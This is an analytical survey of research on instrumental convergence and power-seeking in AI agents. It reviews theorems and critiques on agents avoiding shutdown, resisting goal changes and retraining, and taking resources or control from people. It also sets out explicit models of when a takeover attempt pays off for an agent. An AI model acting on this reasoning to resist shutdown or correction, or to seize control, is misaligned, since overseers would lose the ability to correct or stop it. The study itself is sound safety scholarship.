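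They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach many different tasks. In 2022 they thought it was safe to train agents on individual tasks only because agents couldn't yet learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes, a reason that weakens as agents improve. They also list cases where their result gives no cause for concern, such as an agent whose goals match people's interests or one whose choices are not retargetable.

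However, training doesn't select goals at random from all possible reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit what an agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

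Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. If one of the goals that fit its training would make it accept, another can be made by swapping the reward of shutdown with that of some other new state, one the agent can keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training equally well, since the agent visited neither state in training. But it makes the agent avoid shutdown, because the agent can now collect shutdown's original reward repeatedly. If there are n such states, each gives a different altered goal, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 80 per cent when there are four such states.

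A state qualifies only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the visits to a state where the agent settles add up to 10 if it gets there in one step and 9 if it takes two. With γ at 0.5, they add up to 2 and exactly 1, so the state two steps away does not qualify. Fewer outcomes therefore count against shutdown when the agent is short-sighted.

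Krakovna and Kramar list several other simplifying assumptions in the model. The agent has to learn a goal, rewards can't be negative, and nothing the agent saw in training can be reachable from the new situation. They also assume that training picks at random among all the goals that fit what the agent saw, which is the hardest assumption to accept. An agent that has learned to accept shutdown in a hundred situations will probably accept it in a similar one it hasn't seen. Many goals would lead it to accept shutdown in those hundred situations and reject it in the new one, but their number doesn't show that training is likely to produce one of them.

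### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems do little to show that AI systems will disempower humanity. He focuses on the results of Turner and colleagues but thinks many of his points also apply to the later theorems.

Thorstad's first objection, premise shifting, is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, while the claim that needs support is that AI systems would try to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. POWER is only a good position for achieving goals, and an agent could use it to help people or save the whales. Thorstad also cites an argument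 by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

The objection is right about what the theorems prove, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. But avoiding shutdown matters for human control even if nothing worse follows. If the electrolyte agent disables its off switch to finish its experiments, the laboratory can no longer correct it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also partly addresses this gap by showing when an agent would take resources from a region where people live, though it assumes that the agent cares too little about that region and that taking the resources leaves it better off.

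Thorstad's second objection is to the counting itself. In the example of the junction with two rooms, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so by the second theorem most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland over entering either room. Each state in Dreamland could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Designers who can't get an agent to accept shutdown could then apparently get it to stay in these harmless states for ever.

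Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways. They can accept the conclusion, in which case the danger is easy to fix by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize all these states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second response. But if an agent would treat Dreamland much as it treats shutdown, we can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that a model represents shutdown as a single state.

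In the one-step case, the agent's preference can depend on what counts as a separate outcome. The agent chooses between a room with three outcomes and a Dreamland with 97 states in which it can settle. If every state has its own independent reward, a far-sighted agent prefers Dreamland 97 times in 100. If all the Dreamland states share a single reward, it prefers Dreamland one time in four. The theorems can't be used to determine which model is right, because someone has to decide which outcomes are separate before applying them.

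The best reply is to give up the count and assume something about what agents' goals concern. The electrolyte agent's goal concerns a material in the outside world. Counting sheep, whether one or a thousand, brings it no closer to that material, so all of Dreamland is equally useless to it, while a laboratory with working equipment is useful. The conclusion then holds for agents with goals of that kind, and developers will want to build many of them, but it is no longer a result about most reward functions. Tarsney observes that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals give only limited support to the general thesis of instrumental convergence.

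The reply also makes it harder to treat shutdown as a single outcome, because an agent whose goal concerns the outside world cares about what happens after it is shut down. It could reasonably welcome shutdown if the laboratory would continue the search with a better system, but not if the laboratory would abandon the search.

Thorstad calls his third objection motivational inertness. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the inner states of the left room at 2 and those of the right room at 1. It will choose shutdown. It would choose differently under many rearrangements of these values, but it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

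Thorstad compares this with a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rob her, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes how likely the person was to become a criminal. He thinks the same could be true of a capable agent that learns its values from reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

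Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to favour power-seeking under their conditions, but that designers don't choose reward functions arbitrarily, though it may still be hard to specify one without bad incentives. Krakovna and Kramar offer a stronger reply. Their rearrangements change a goal only where training left it open, so an agent's good behaviour in training can't rule out the altered goals. But their reply works only if training is roughly as likely to produce an altered goal as the original, which they assume rather than show. Thorstad's comparison has a similar gap, because he assumes that an agent learns morality as reliably as a decent person does. Both sides need evidence about which goals training produces.

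### Turner's later view

Turner has since strongly criticised applying his own theorems to trained systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his introduction to the original paper, saying that the paper's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argues that the paper gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning.

During training, reward determines how an algorithm adjusts a neural network, making some behaviours more likely and others less likely. The resulting network may not be trying to obtain reward, especially in situations unlike its training. A proof about the policies that maximize a reward function therefore doesn't necessarily describe a network trained with that function. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces a revised text of the original paper, with a footnote acknowledging that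 the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. According to the footnote, this is roughly true for a chess program rewarded only for winning but untrue in some other cases.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) criticized prominent counting arguments about deceptive AI systems. He also argued that there was too little evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without someone directing them towards large-scale tasks.

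Turner's criticism of the role of reward weakens the original theorems about optimal policies more than the later work. He wrote in the 2023 note that the paper on retargetability treats reward functions more realistically, and Krakovna and Kramar start from whatever goal an agent has learned, which need not match the reward its developers used. If a trained agent does plan towards a goal of its own, its reasons to stay in operation and keep useful options open depend on that goal, however the agent acquired it.

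## How much can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Turner and colleagues asked what an agent in a Markov decision process is likely to do across all the goals it might have. Two philosophers have since asked the same question about decisions in general. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds little support for most of Bostrom's list. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that knowing this often isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

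Gallow first distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. The electrolyte agent can be in the same position. Suppose a second cluster would raise its chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, but the time spent applying for one would lower its chance by 6 percentage points, and half of all applications fail. Its chance of success would be 59 per cent if it applied, so it should not apply.

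Some people answer that a superintelligence could get resources at low cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the cost is low is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow represents an agent's desires by assigning a number to each world, a complete way things might turn out. An observer who knows nothing about the desires treats these numbers as independent random draws, with the same average for every world and a distribution symmetric about that average. A world includes the agent's own choices, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of π can dislike stopping to gather resources, whatever those resources would bring later.

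Under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer any act A to any act B as to prefer B to A, however the decision is set up. If it has only two acts to choose from, the observer can predict its choice no better than chance.

With three or more acts available, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several possible worlds, so it is less likely to be very high or very low than the utility of a single world. Suppose one act leads to a single known world, while each of two others gives even odds of two worlds. If the worlds' utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst. Its chance of being best never exceeds half in this example, however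 unpredictable the two gambles become, because half the time its world is worse than average.

Gallow finds that when decisions come in sequence, agents are biased towards keeping more choices for later. Suppose a host offers an agent a different prize each day for five days. Each day the agent can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait, but it must take the fifth prize if it gets that far. The first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent waits on the first day four times in five. This holds whether the agent commits to a whole plan at the start or decides afresh each day, taking into account what it expects to choose later. In other decisions, the size of the bias may differ between these two kinds of agent.

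Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires for much the same reason. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Because the agent may care about the change itself, getting a with its old desires and getting a with new ones are different worlds. Changing its desires leads to one world, while keeping them lets it choose whichever of two other worlds it prefers. If the values it assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

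### Why he finds no bias towards survival or resources

These biases don't always favour the other items on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own reasoning can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards, so the improvement may leave more to chance. The future may also be less predictable if a highly disruptive agent survives than if it doesn't.

Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that having more choices is different from surviving. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round that kills it one time in six. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of nine rounds, it has ten plans, from stopping at once to playing all nine, and nine of them begin with roulette. If it were equally likely to choose each plan, it would have a 90 per cent chance of playing the first round, even though playing all nine would give it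 only a 19 per cent chance of survival.

The example depends on the safe option ending the game. Agents that stay alive usually make more decisions, and in those cases the same bias favours survival. But Gallow is right that we have to check this for each decision. He also points out that a bias can favour a choice that is still unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but few will say 500,000,000.

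When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow, 2023) online, a commenter objected that none of its models included actions like gaining resources or improving technology, so they could hardly show whether agents would favour such actions. Gallow replied that his proofs covered every decision, including ones with those actions. For any two complete plans, an agent that sticks to its plan is as likely to prefer one as the other. Plans that begin by seeking power are more numerous, which favours them, but less predictable, which counts against them, and he said he had no idea which would matter more.

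The commenter answered that comparing plans in pairs was the wrong test. Even if both plans in any pair were equally likely to be the better one, most of the best plans could still begin with improving technology. The prize game shows this is possible, since the agent is equally likely to prefer either prize in any pair but usually waits on the first day.

Whether an agent with unknown goals can be expected to build technology depends on how it values similar outcomes. Suppose an agent has three moves with a dial that starts at 0, and cares only about where the dial ends up. Each move shifts the dial one notch up or down. The agent can instead use its first move to build a motor, and then each of its other two moves shifts the dial ten notches. Without the motor, the dial can end at −3, −1, 1 or 3. With it, the dial can end at −20, 0 or 20. If the value of each position is drawn independently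 from the same distribution, there is a 4 in 7 chance that the agent does best without the motor. If the agent instead wants the dial as high as possible, or as low as possible, it always builds the motor.

Resources and technology often work like the motor, because they let an agent go further in any direction it chooses. They are most useful to agents that want more of something, such as more energy storage in a battery. Gallow's model draws desires independently and so rarely produces such agents, which is a good reason to doubt that the goals in the model resemble the ones developers will give their systems. But an observer who assumes that agents want more of something is no longer ignorant of their goals.

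### Tarsney's four ways of having more power

Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He considers finite decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and the agent reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each complete strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. At each position in the tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, including any mixture it can get by randomizing.

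He then supposes that the agent's utility function is randomly generated, which requires three things:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
- The agent almost certainly cares about something, so the chance that it values all outcomes equally is zero.

A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if such an agent, choosing between two positions, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the condition must hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets the three requirements.

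Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen: a better battery, a better vaccine or a better solar cell. A small grant lets an agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. A large grant lets it raise that probability to 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better with the large grant. Tarsney calls this relation interiority, because the large grant extends the range of probabilities the agent can choose from in every direction.

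Suppose a restricted grant offers everything the small grant does, plus the option of an 80 per cent chance of a battery. An agent that cares only about batteries prefers the restricted grant, but one that cares only about vaccines is indifferent. Tarsney calls this relation between the two grants inclusion. His other two relations allow outcomes to be relabelled, so a position with good prospects for a vaccine can count as equal to one with the same prospects for a battery.

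| Relation | What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the weaker position's lotteries, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | All the weaker position's lotteries, with room to improve in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
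| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More than half the time |

Permuted inclusion gives the weakest result because an extra lottery may help only agents that would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, one position offers a single lottery, and the other offers a choice of two:

| Lottery | Battery | Vaccine | Solar cell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
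| First position | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Second position, option 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Second position, option 2 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |

Option 1 is the first position's lottery with the battery and vaccine swapped, so by this relation the second position gives more power. But agents that prefer a battery to a vaccine choose the first position, those that prefer a vaccine choose the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. Option 2 makes the second position better for agents that already favoured it and changes nobody's choice. Permuted interiority avoids this problem, because the extra room in every direction leads some agents that were nearly indifferent between the original lotteries and the copy to choose the second position.

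The results also show that agents may accept risks to gain power. Suppose an agent values the battery at 1, the vaccine at 0.5 and the solar cell at 0. The small grant is worth 0.625 to it and the large one 0.85. It would give up the small grant for a chance at the large one, even with a risk of up to about 26 per cent of getting only the solar cell instead.

Tarsney applies inclusion to survival, which Gallow's model does not generally favour. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If the agent could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it that lottery and usually others too. Tarsney acknowledges that this argument requires some idealization. For example, if the laboratory would replace the agent only once it was switched off, shutdown would offer a lottery that the agent couldn't get by doing nothing.

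Gallow's and Tarsney's results differ partly because of what their agents can care about. Gallow's agents can care about which act they took, so accepting a large grant and accepting a small one never lead to the same world, and neither set of lotteries can contain the other. An agent might, for example, dislike large grants. Tarsney agrees that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have arbitrarily strong aversions to particular actions. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney suggests, without proving it, that such agents might still be more likely, on balance, to choose power.

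### Choices that power does not settle

None of Tarsney's four relations ranks every pair of positions. He proves that no other relation can both rank every pair and predict which position a random agent is at least as likely to choose under every distribution he allows.

His proof compares two positions an agent could be in when there are four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half, leaving each of the others at one-sixth.

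An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected utility is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second, where it can raise the probability of a good one, so it chooses the first. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second, so it chooses the second. An agent with evenly spaced utilities of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 has an expected utility of 2/3 in either position.

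Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents make opposite choices in this example, so an observer who doesn't know which kind is more common can't say which position a random agent will probably choose. Tarsney considers measuring power as the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets, but the two positions get the same score on this measure. Turner and colleagues' POWER avoids the problem only by starting from a chosen distribution of reward functions.

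Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than that, whatever its goals. No agent is likely to have such power in practice, but having slightly less control lowers an agent's expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on what it already has. Suppose an agent in the second position could try for absolute power, but failure would bring its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent expects 1/2 if it doesn't try, so it would accept up to a 1/2 chance of failure. The easy-to-please agent expects 5/6, so it would accept up to a 1/6 chance. In the first position, where it already gets the best it can, the easy-to-please agent would accept no risk.

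Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world with many strong parties. In such a world, even the most powerful can't control everything, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. An agent asking for a larger share of a laboratory's cluster is in the second situation, so its likely behaviour depends much more on its goal and on how the laboratory treats requests than on general facts about power. Tarsney's definitions leave open whether an agent's gain in power comes at other people's expense.

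### What it means to promote a goal

Gallow and Tarsney ask which option has the highest expected utility. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks instead when an agent has any reason at all to seek resources. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin argues that defenders of instrumental convergence need an account of promotion, and that the available accounts don't support their view.

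The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what to compare the action with. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing. If an applicant will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

Comparing the chance of success before and after the action also fails. Suppose a researcher has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if they publish regularly, 75 per cent if they publish occasionally and almost zero if they never publish. Because the researcher will probably publish regularly, the chance of tenure before the decision is about 91 per cent. Publishing occasionally would lower that chance, so it would count as working against tenure, even though it is far better than never publishing.

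Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that extreme resources promote almost any goal is likewise incomplete without a stated alternative. If the alternative is no resources, the claim is plausible but not very worrying, since few agents will face only those two options. If the alternative is moderate resources, the claim would be worrying, but it is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

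A defender can reply that some goals are open-ended, such as calculating digits of π, where an agent could always use another computer. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown most possible goals are like this. Even for open-ended goals, pursuing extreme rather than moderate resources may not raise the chance of success, because it is harder and can fail in worse ways.

The first answer is effective against a claim about almost all possible goals. It is less reassuring about the agents people build, because companies and laboratories have many open-ended aims, such as better batteries or higher profits. The second answer depends on how difficult and risky it is to get more resources. That difficulty and risk could differ between agents, and we can't work them out from the definition of promotion.

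Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. Counting one more grain of sand does this for an agent that wants to count them all, but merely having more money doesn't. On this account alone, ordering a solvent wouldn't promote the search for an electrolyte either, because the world contains no better electrolyte when the solvent arrives. An account that leaves out such ordinary means is little help in predicting which means an agent will use. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with an account based on probability, which brings back the need to name an alternative.

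### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

Suppose the laboratory plans to retrain the electrolyte agent in June to work on solar cells, and the agent could prevent this but chooses not to. Until June it has the electrolyte goal and works towards it. After June it does no electrolyte research, but it no longer has that goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. An agent that gives up its goals therefore need not be instrumentally irrational, though they don't claim that agents will give up their goals.

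Critics reply that the agent makes its mistake when it decides not to prevent the retraining. At that moment it still wants the electrolyte, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to finding one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a present goal if it will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. But the critics object to the agent's neglect of the means now, and the later failure is only the result. If the agent burned its only stock of lithium in May, it would make its mistake in May, even if the experiment that needed the lithium was not due until July. Southan and colleagues need a reason to treat the goal differently from the lithium, and the agent's loss of interest in June isn't obviously one.

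The argument also assumes that an irrational agent must be irrational at some particular time. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who puts off a book until tomorrow every day for ten years might be an example. If Tenenbaum is right, an agent may have been irrational to abandon a goal even if it was not irrational at any moment.

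In decision theory, whether an agent would resist a change to its goals depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future. The usual argument that a utility maximizer will never knowingly alter its utility function, set out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, assumes that the agent judges the whole future by its current function. An agent that judged each month by the goal it had that month could count the solar research as equally good and would have no reason to prevent the retraining. But it would have an incentive to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve.

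Having a goal at one time therefore doesn't by itself commit an agent to keeping it. Developers will often want some persistence, because an agent that drifted away from its task would be of little use. The laboratory wants its agent to continue the electrolyte search until someone responsible changes the task, and not to resist the change.

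## When the usefulness of power leads an agent to take it from people

As Gallow points out, an agent can find power useful without pursuing it. It can also pursue power without taking any from people. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often treat as one. Goal Realization holds that certain things, such as money or survival, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that such agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

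Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek power over everyone else, and he thinks this is partly because most find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

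Extra computing time would help the electrolyte agent, so it will probably request some if the form takes five minutes. It would seize the whole cluster only if it also cared little about what the staff would lose and expected the seizure to work.

### Whether misaligned goals are enough

Many writers supply the missing step by arguing that developers will deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals people wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

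He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to lead an agent to disempower people. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, the agent may give that harm considerable weight, but it can achieve so much of some other goal that the gains outweigh the harm. For example, an agent that valued each new battery design at 1 and human disempowerment at −1,000 would disempower people if doing so brought it 1,001 more designs.

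Thorstad doubts that training will produce either kind. In Stuart Russell's example, developers tell a system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. One simple game-playing agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, but Thorstad argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations.

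He is right that developers no longer have to express a goal as one short formula, which caused the trouble in many older examples. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that a model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but an agent might not reject a less obvious one that it came up with itself during a long task. An agent can also understand what people want without wanting it, like the agent in Soares and colleagues' example that knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Tests of current AI agents give more direct evidence of what they do.

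*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that we should at least take seriously the view that a misaligned system as capable as people would lead to a takeover. One objection is that such a system might reach its goal better through specialized means than through a general one such as power. The paper replies that companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, and it doubts that such systems would gain too little from having great power rather than moderate power. Even if that is right, an agent has to weigh the gain against the risks of seeking great power and against what it could achieve without seeking it.

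### What would make taking power worthwhile

In an essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith writes that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. He sets out what has to be true of an agent before it would take power in ways people didn't intend.

The agent must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider taking power as one of its options. It must also care about results in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith expects agents to meet or nearly meet these conditions by default, because companies want agents that can run a week-long project or help a business grow over five years. He sees no strong commercial reason to build agents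 that plan over an unlimited period.

Carlsmith is much less sure that taking power would be an agent's best choice. Whether it is depends on how the agent's best plan for taking power compares with its best plan that doesn't involve taking any. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. Her decision depends on how much she likes her current job and salary, how much she would value $10 million if she had to live in hiding, how much she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

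As in the earlier gamble for absolute power, how much risk an agent should accept depends on what it already has. If an attempt to take power is worth 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, an agent whose lawful prospects are worth 0.9 gains from trying, on average, only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If its lawful prospects are worth only 0.2, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

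More generally, let p be the probability of success, S the value of the agent's lawful prospects, G the value of success, F the value of failure and I the cost of what the agent would have to do, including any objection it has to doing it. If the agent pays that cost whether or not it succeeds, the attempt is worthwhile when:

p > (S + I − F) / (G − F)

The table changes one of these values at a time.

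| Change | Chance needed if lawful prospects are worth 0.9 | Chance needed if they are worth 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 20% |
| Lawful prospects improve by 0.05 | 95% | 25% |
| Failure is worth −1 instead of 0 | 95% | 60% |
| Success is worth 0.8 instead of 1 | Never worthwhile | 25% |
| The attempt itself costs 0.15 | Never worthwhile | 35% |

Success might be worth less to the agent because the struggle would damage what it hoped to control, or because it would have to share control with other AI systems. A moral objection to deceiving people would also make the attempt less appealing. A modest change of either kind is enough to deter the agent with good lawful prospects. The agent with poor prospects would still be willing to try, and making failure worse for it would deter it most. Carlsmith urges great caution about deterring AI systems in that way, for both ethical and practical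 reasons.

Developers can change an agent's motives, its options or both. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. He thinks AI researchers have focused too much on the extremes of an agent that would be safe with any amount of power and one that could do no harm whatever its motives.

The risk of shutdown also affects the comparison. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that receives a reward of 1 at each step until people shut it down, which they do with probability d at each step. With a discount factor of γ, remaining under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)). Taking control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, because the agent loses C and the current step's reward but can then run forever.

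With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, remaining under control is worth about 50 to the agent and taking control is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward deducted for taking control. The agent therefore gains by taking control if C is less than about 49. With γ at 0.9 and the same chance of shutdown, the values are about 9.2 and 9 − C, so the agent would not take control even if C were zero.

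Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take power always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the far-sighted agent would need about a 51 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile when C is 0, and about 61 per cent when C is 10. People could also remove its incentive by promising never to shut it down, since remaining under control would then be worth 100, but they would be giving up the control they wanted to protect. Saklakov concludes that aligned agents have no reason to confront people, but this follows directly from representing alignment as an extremely high cost of confrontation.

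### Better offers and near-certain success

Another way to raise the threshold is to lawfully give an agent some of what it would otherwise have to take. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests doing this for unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, so that the agent's best way to satisfy them is no longer to get around its developers' control.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would, for example, prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A system with an even chance of a successful takeover would cooperate only in return for more than half of all resources if it valued every unit equally, but for anything over a quarter if its utility rose with the square root of its share.

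*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* objects that an AI system with many preferences will be insatiable as a whole if even one of them is. This is true, but the size of the unsatisfied part matters. Suppose a lawful arrangement gives an agent 95 per cent of the value it would get from taking over, and only taking over could provide the rest. The agent will always want more, but a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent.

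The objection is much stronger if the agent is almost sure to succeed. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature on AI risk was about this case, in which a superintelligent system could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided the actions it objected to most. It would then take over even for a slight gain, which fits Tarsney's result that near-absolute power attracts agents with almost any goal.

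Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI capabilities rose very quickly, but he doesn't think it is inevitable. Other capable AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to guard against a takeover. That protection would depend on those systems not joining the takeover or seizing power for themselves. He also thinks that if developers could reliably give an agent a long list of objections, including to hacking, manipulation and anything people would disapprove of at the time, the agent would have trouble finding a way around them.

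### When one agent's power comes at another's expense

Some kinds of power are rivalrous, which means that one agent can have more only if another has less. An hour on the laboratory's cluster is rivalrous because the staff can't use it while the agent does, whereas everyone can use a better method of simulating solvents. Control over shutdown is inherently rivalrous, since the agent can't be sure of staying on as long as people can switch it off.

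Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended POWER to games with several players, each with a randomly drawn goal. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get if the others kept their current strategies, averaged over its possible goals.

Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first gets a point if the sides match and the second gets a point if they don't. If both always show heads, the first player gets a point every time, so its POWER is 1. The second player's POWER is also 1, because it could get a point every time by switching to tails. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point whatever it does, so their POWER adds up to 1 instead of 2.

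Stavrianos proved that in every constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' combined POWER is at least that total. The two are equal exactly when every player is already making its best reply to the others. Combined POWER can be higher when players make mistakes, because several of them can then be in a position to win at once. When no player makes mistakes, one can gain POWER only if another loses it.

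People and AI systems are rarely in a constant-sum game, since both can benefit from a better battery. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to this work, reports a partial result for the opposite case, where all players receive the same reward. In that case, POWER is not scarce in the relevant sense. The follow-up hypothesizes that how scarce POWER is depends on how closely the players' goals agree.

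Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, explored cases between these extremes by simulating a human and an AI system moving through a 31-cell maze. They first trained the simulated human to pursue randomly drawn goals. They then fixed its behaviour and trained the AI system to pursue its own random goals as well as possible given what the human would do. This order represents an AI system that learns much faster than people can adapt to it.

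The two agents had unrelated goals. For every combination of their positions, the researchers calculated each agent's POWER, and then measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that combinations that give one agent high POWER tend to give the other low POWER.

| Agents | Can occupy the same cell | Can't occupy the same cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
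| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in every version, even though the goals were not opposed. Preventing the agents from sharing a cell reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had more POWER when they kept out of each other's way, but increased it between far-sighted ones. The far-sighted AI system had the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised γ above about 0.9.

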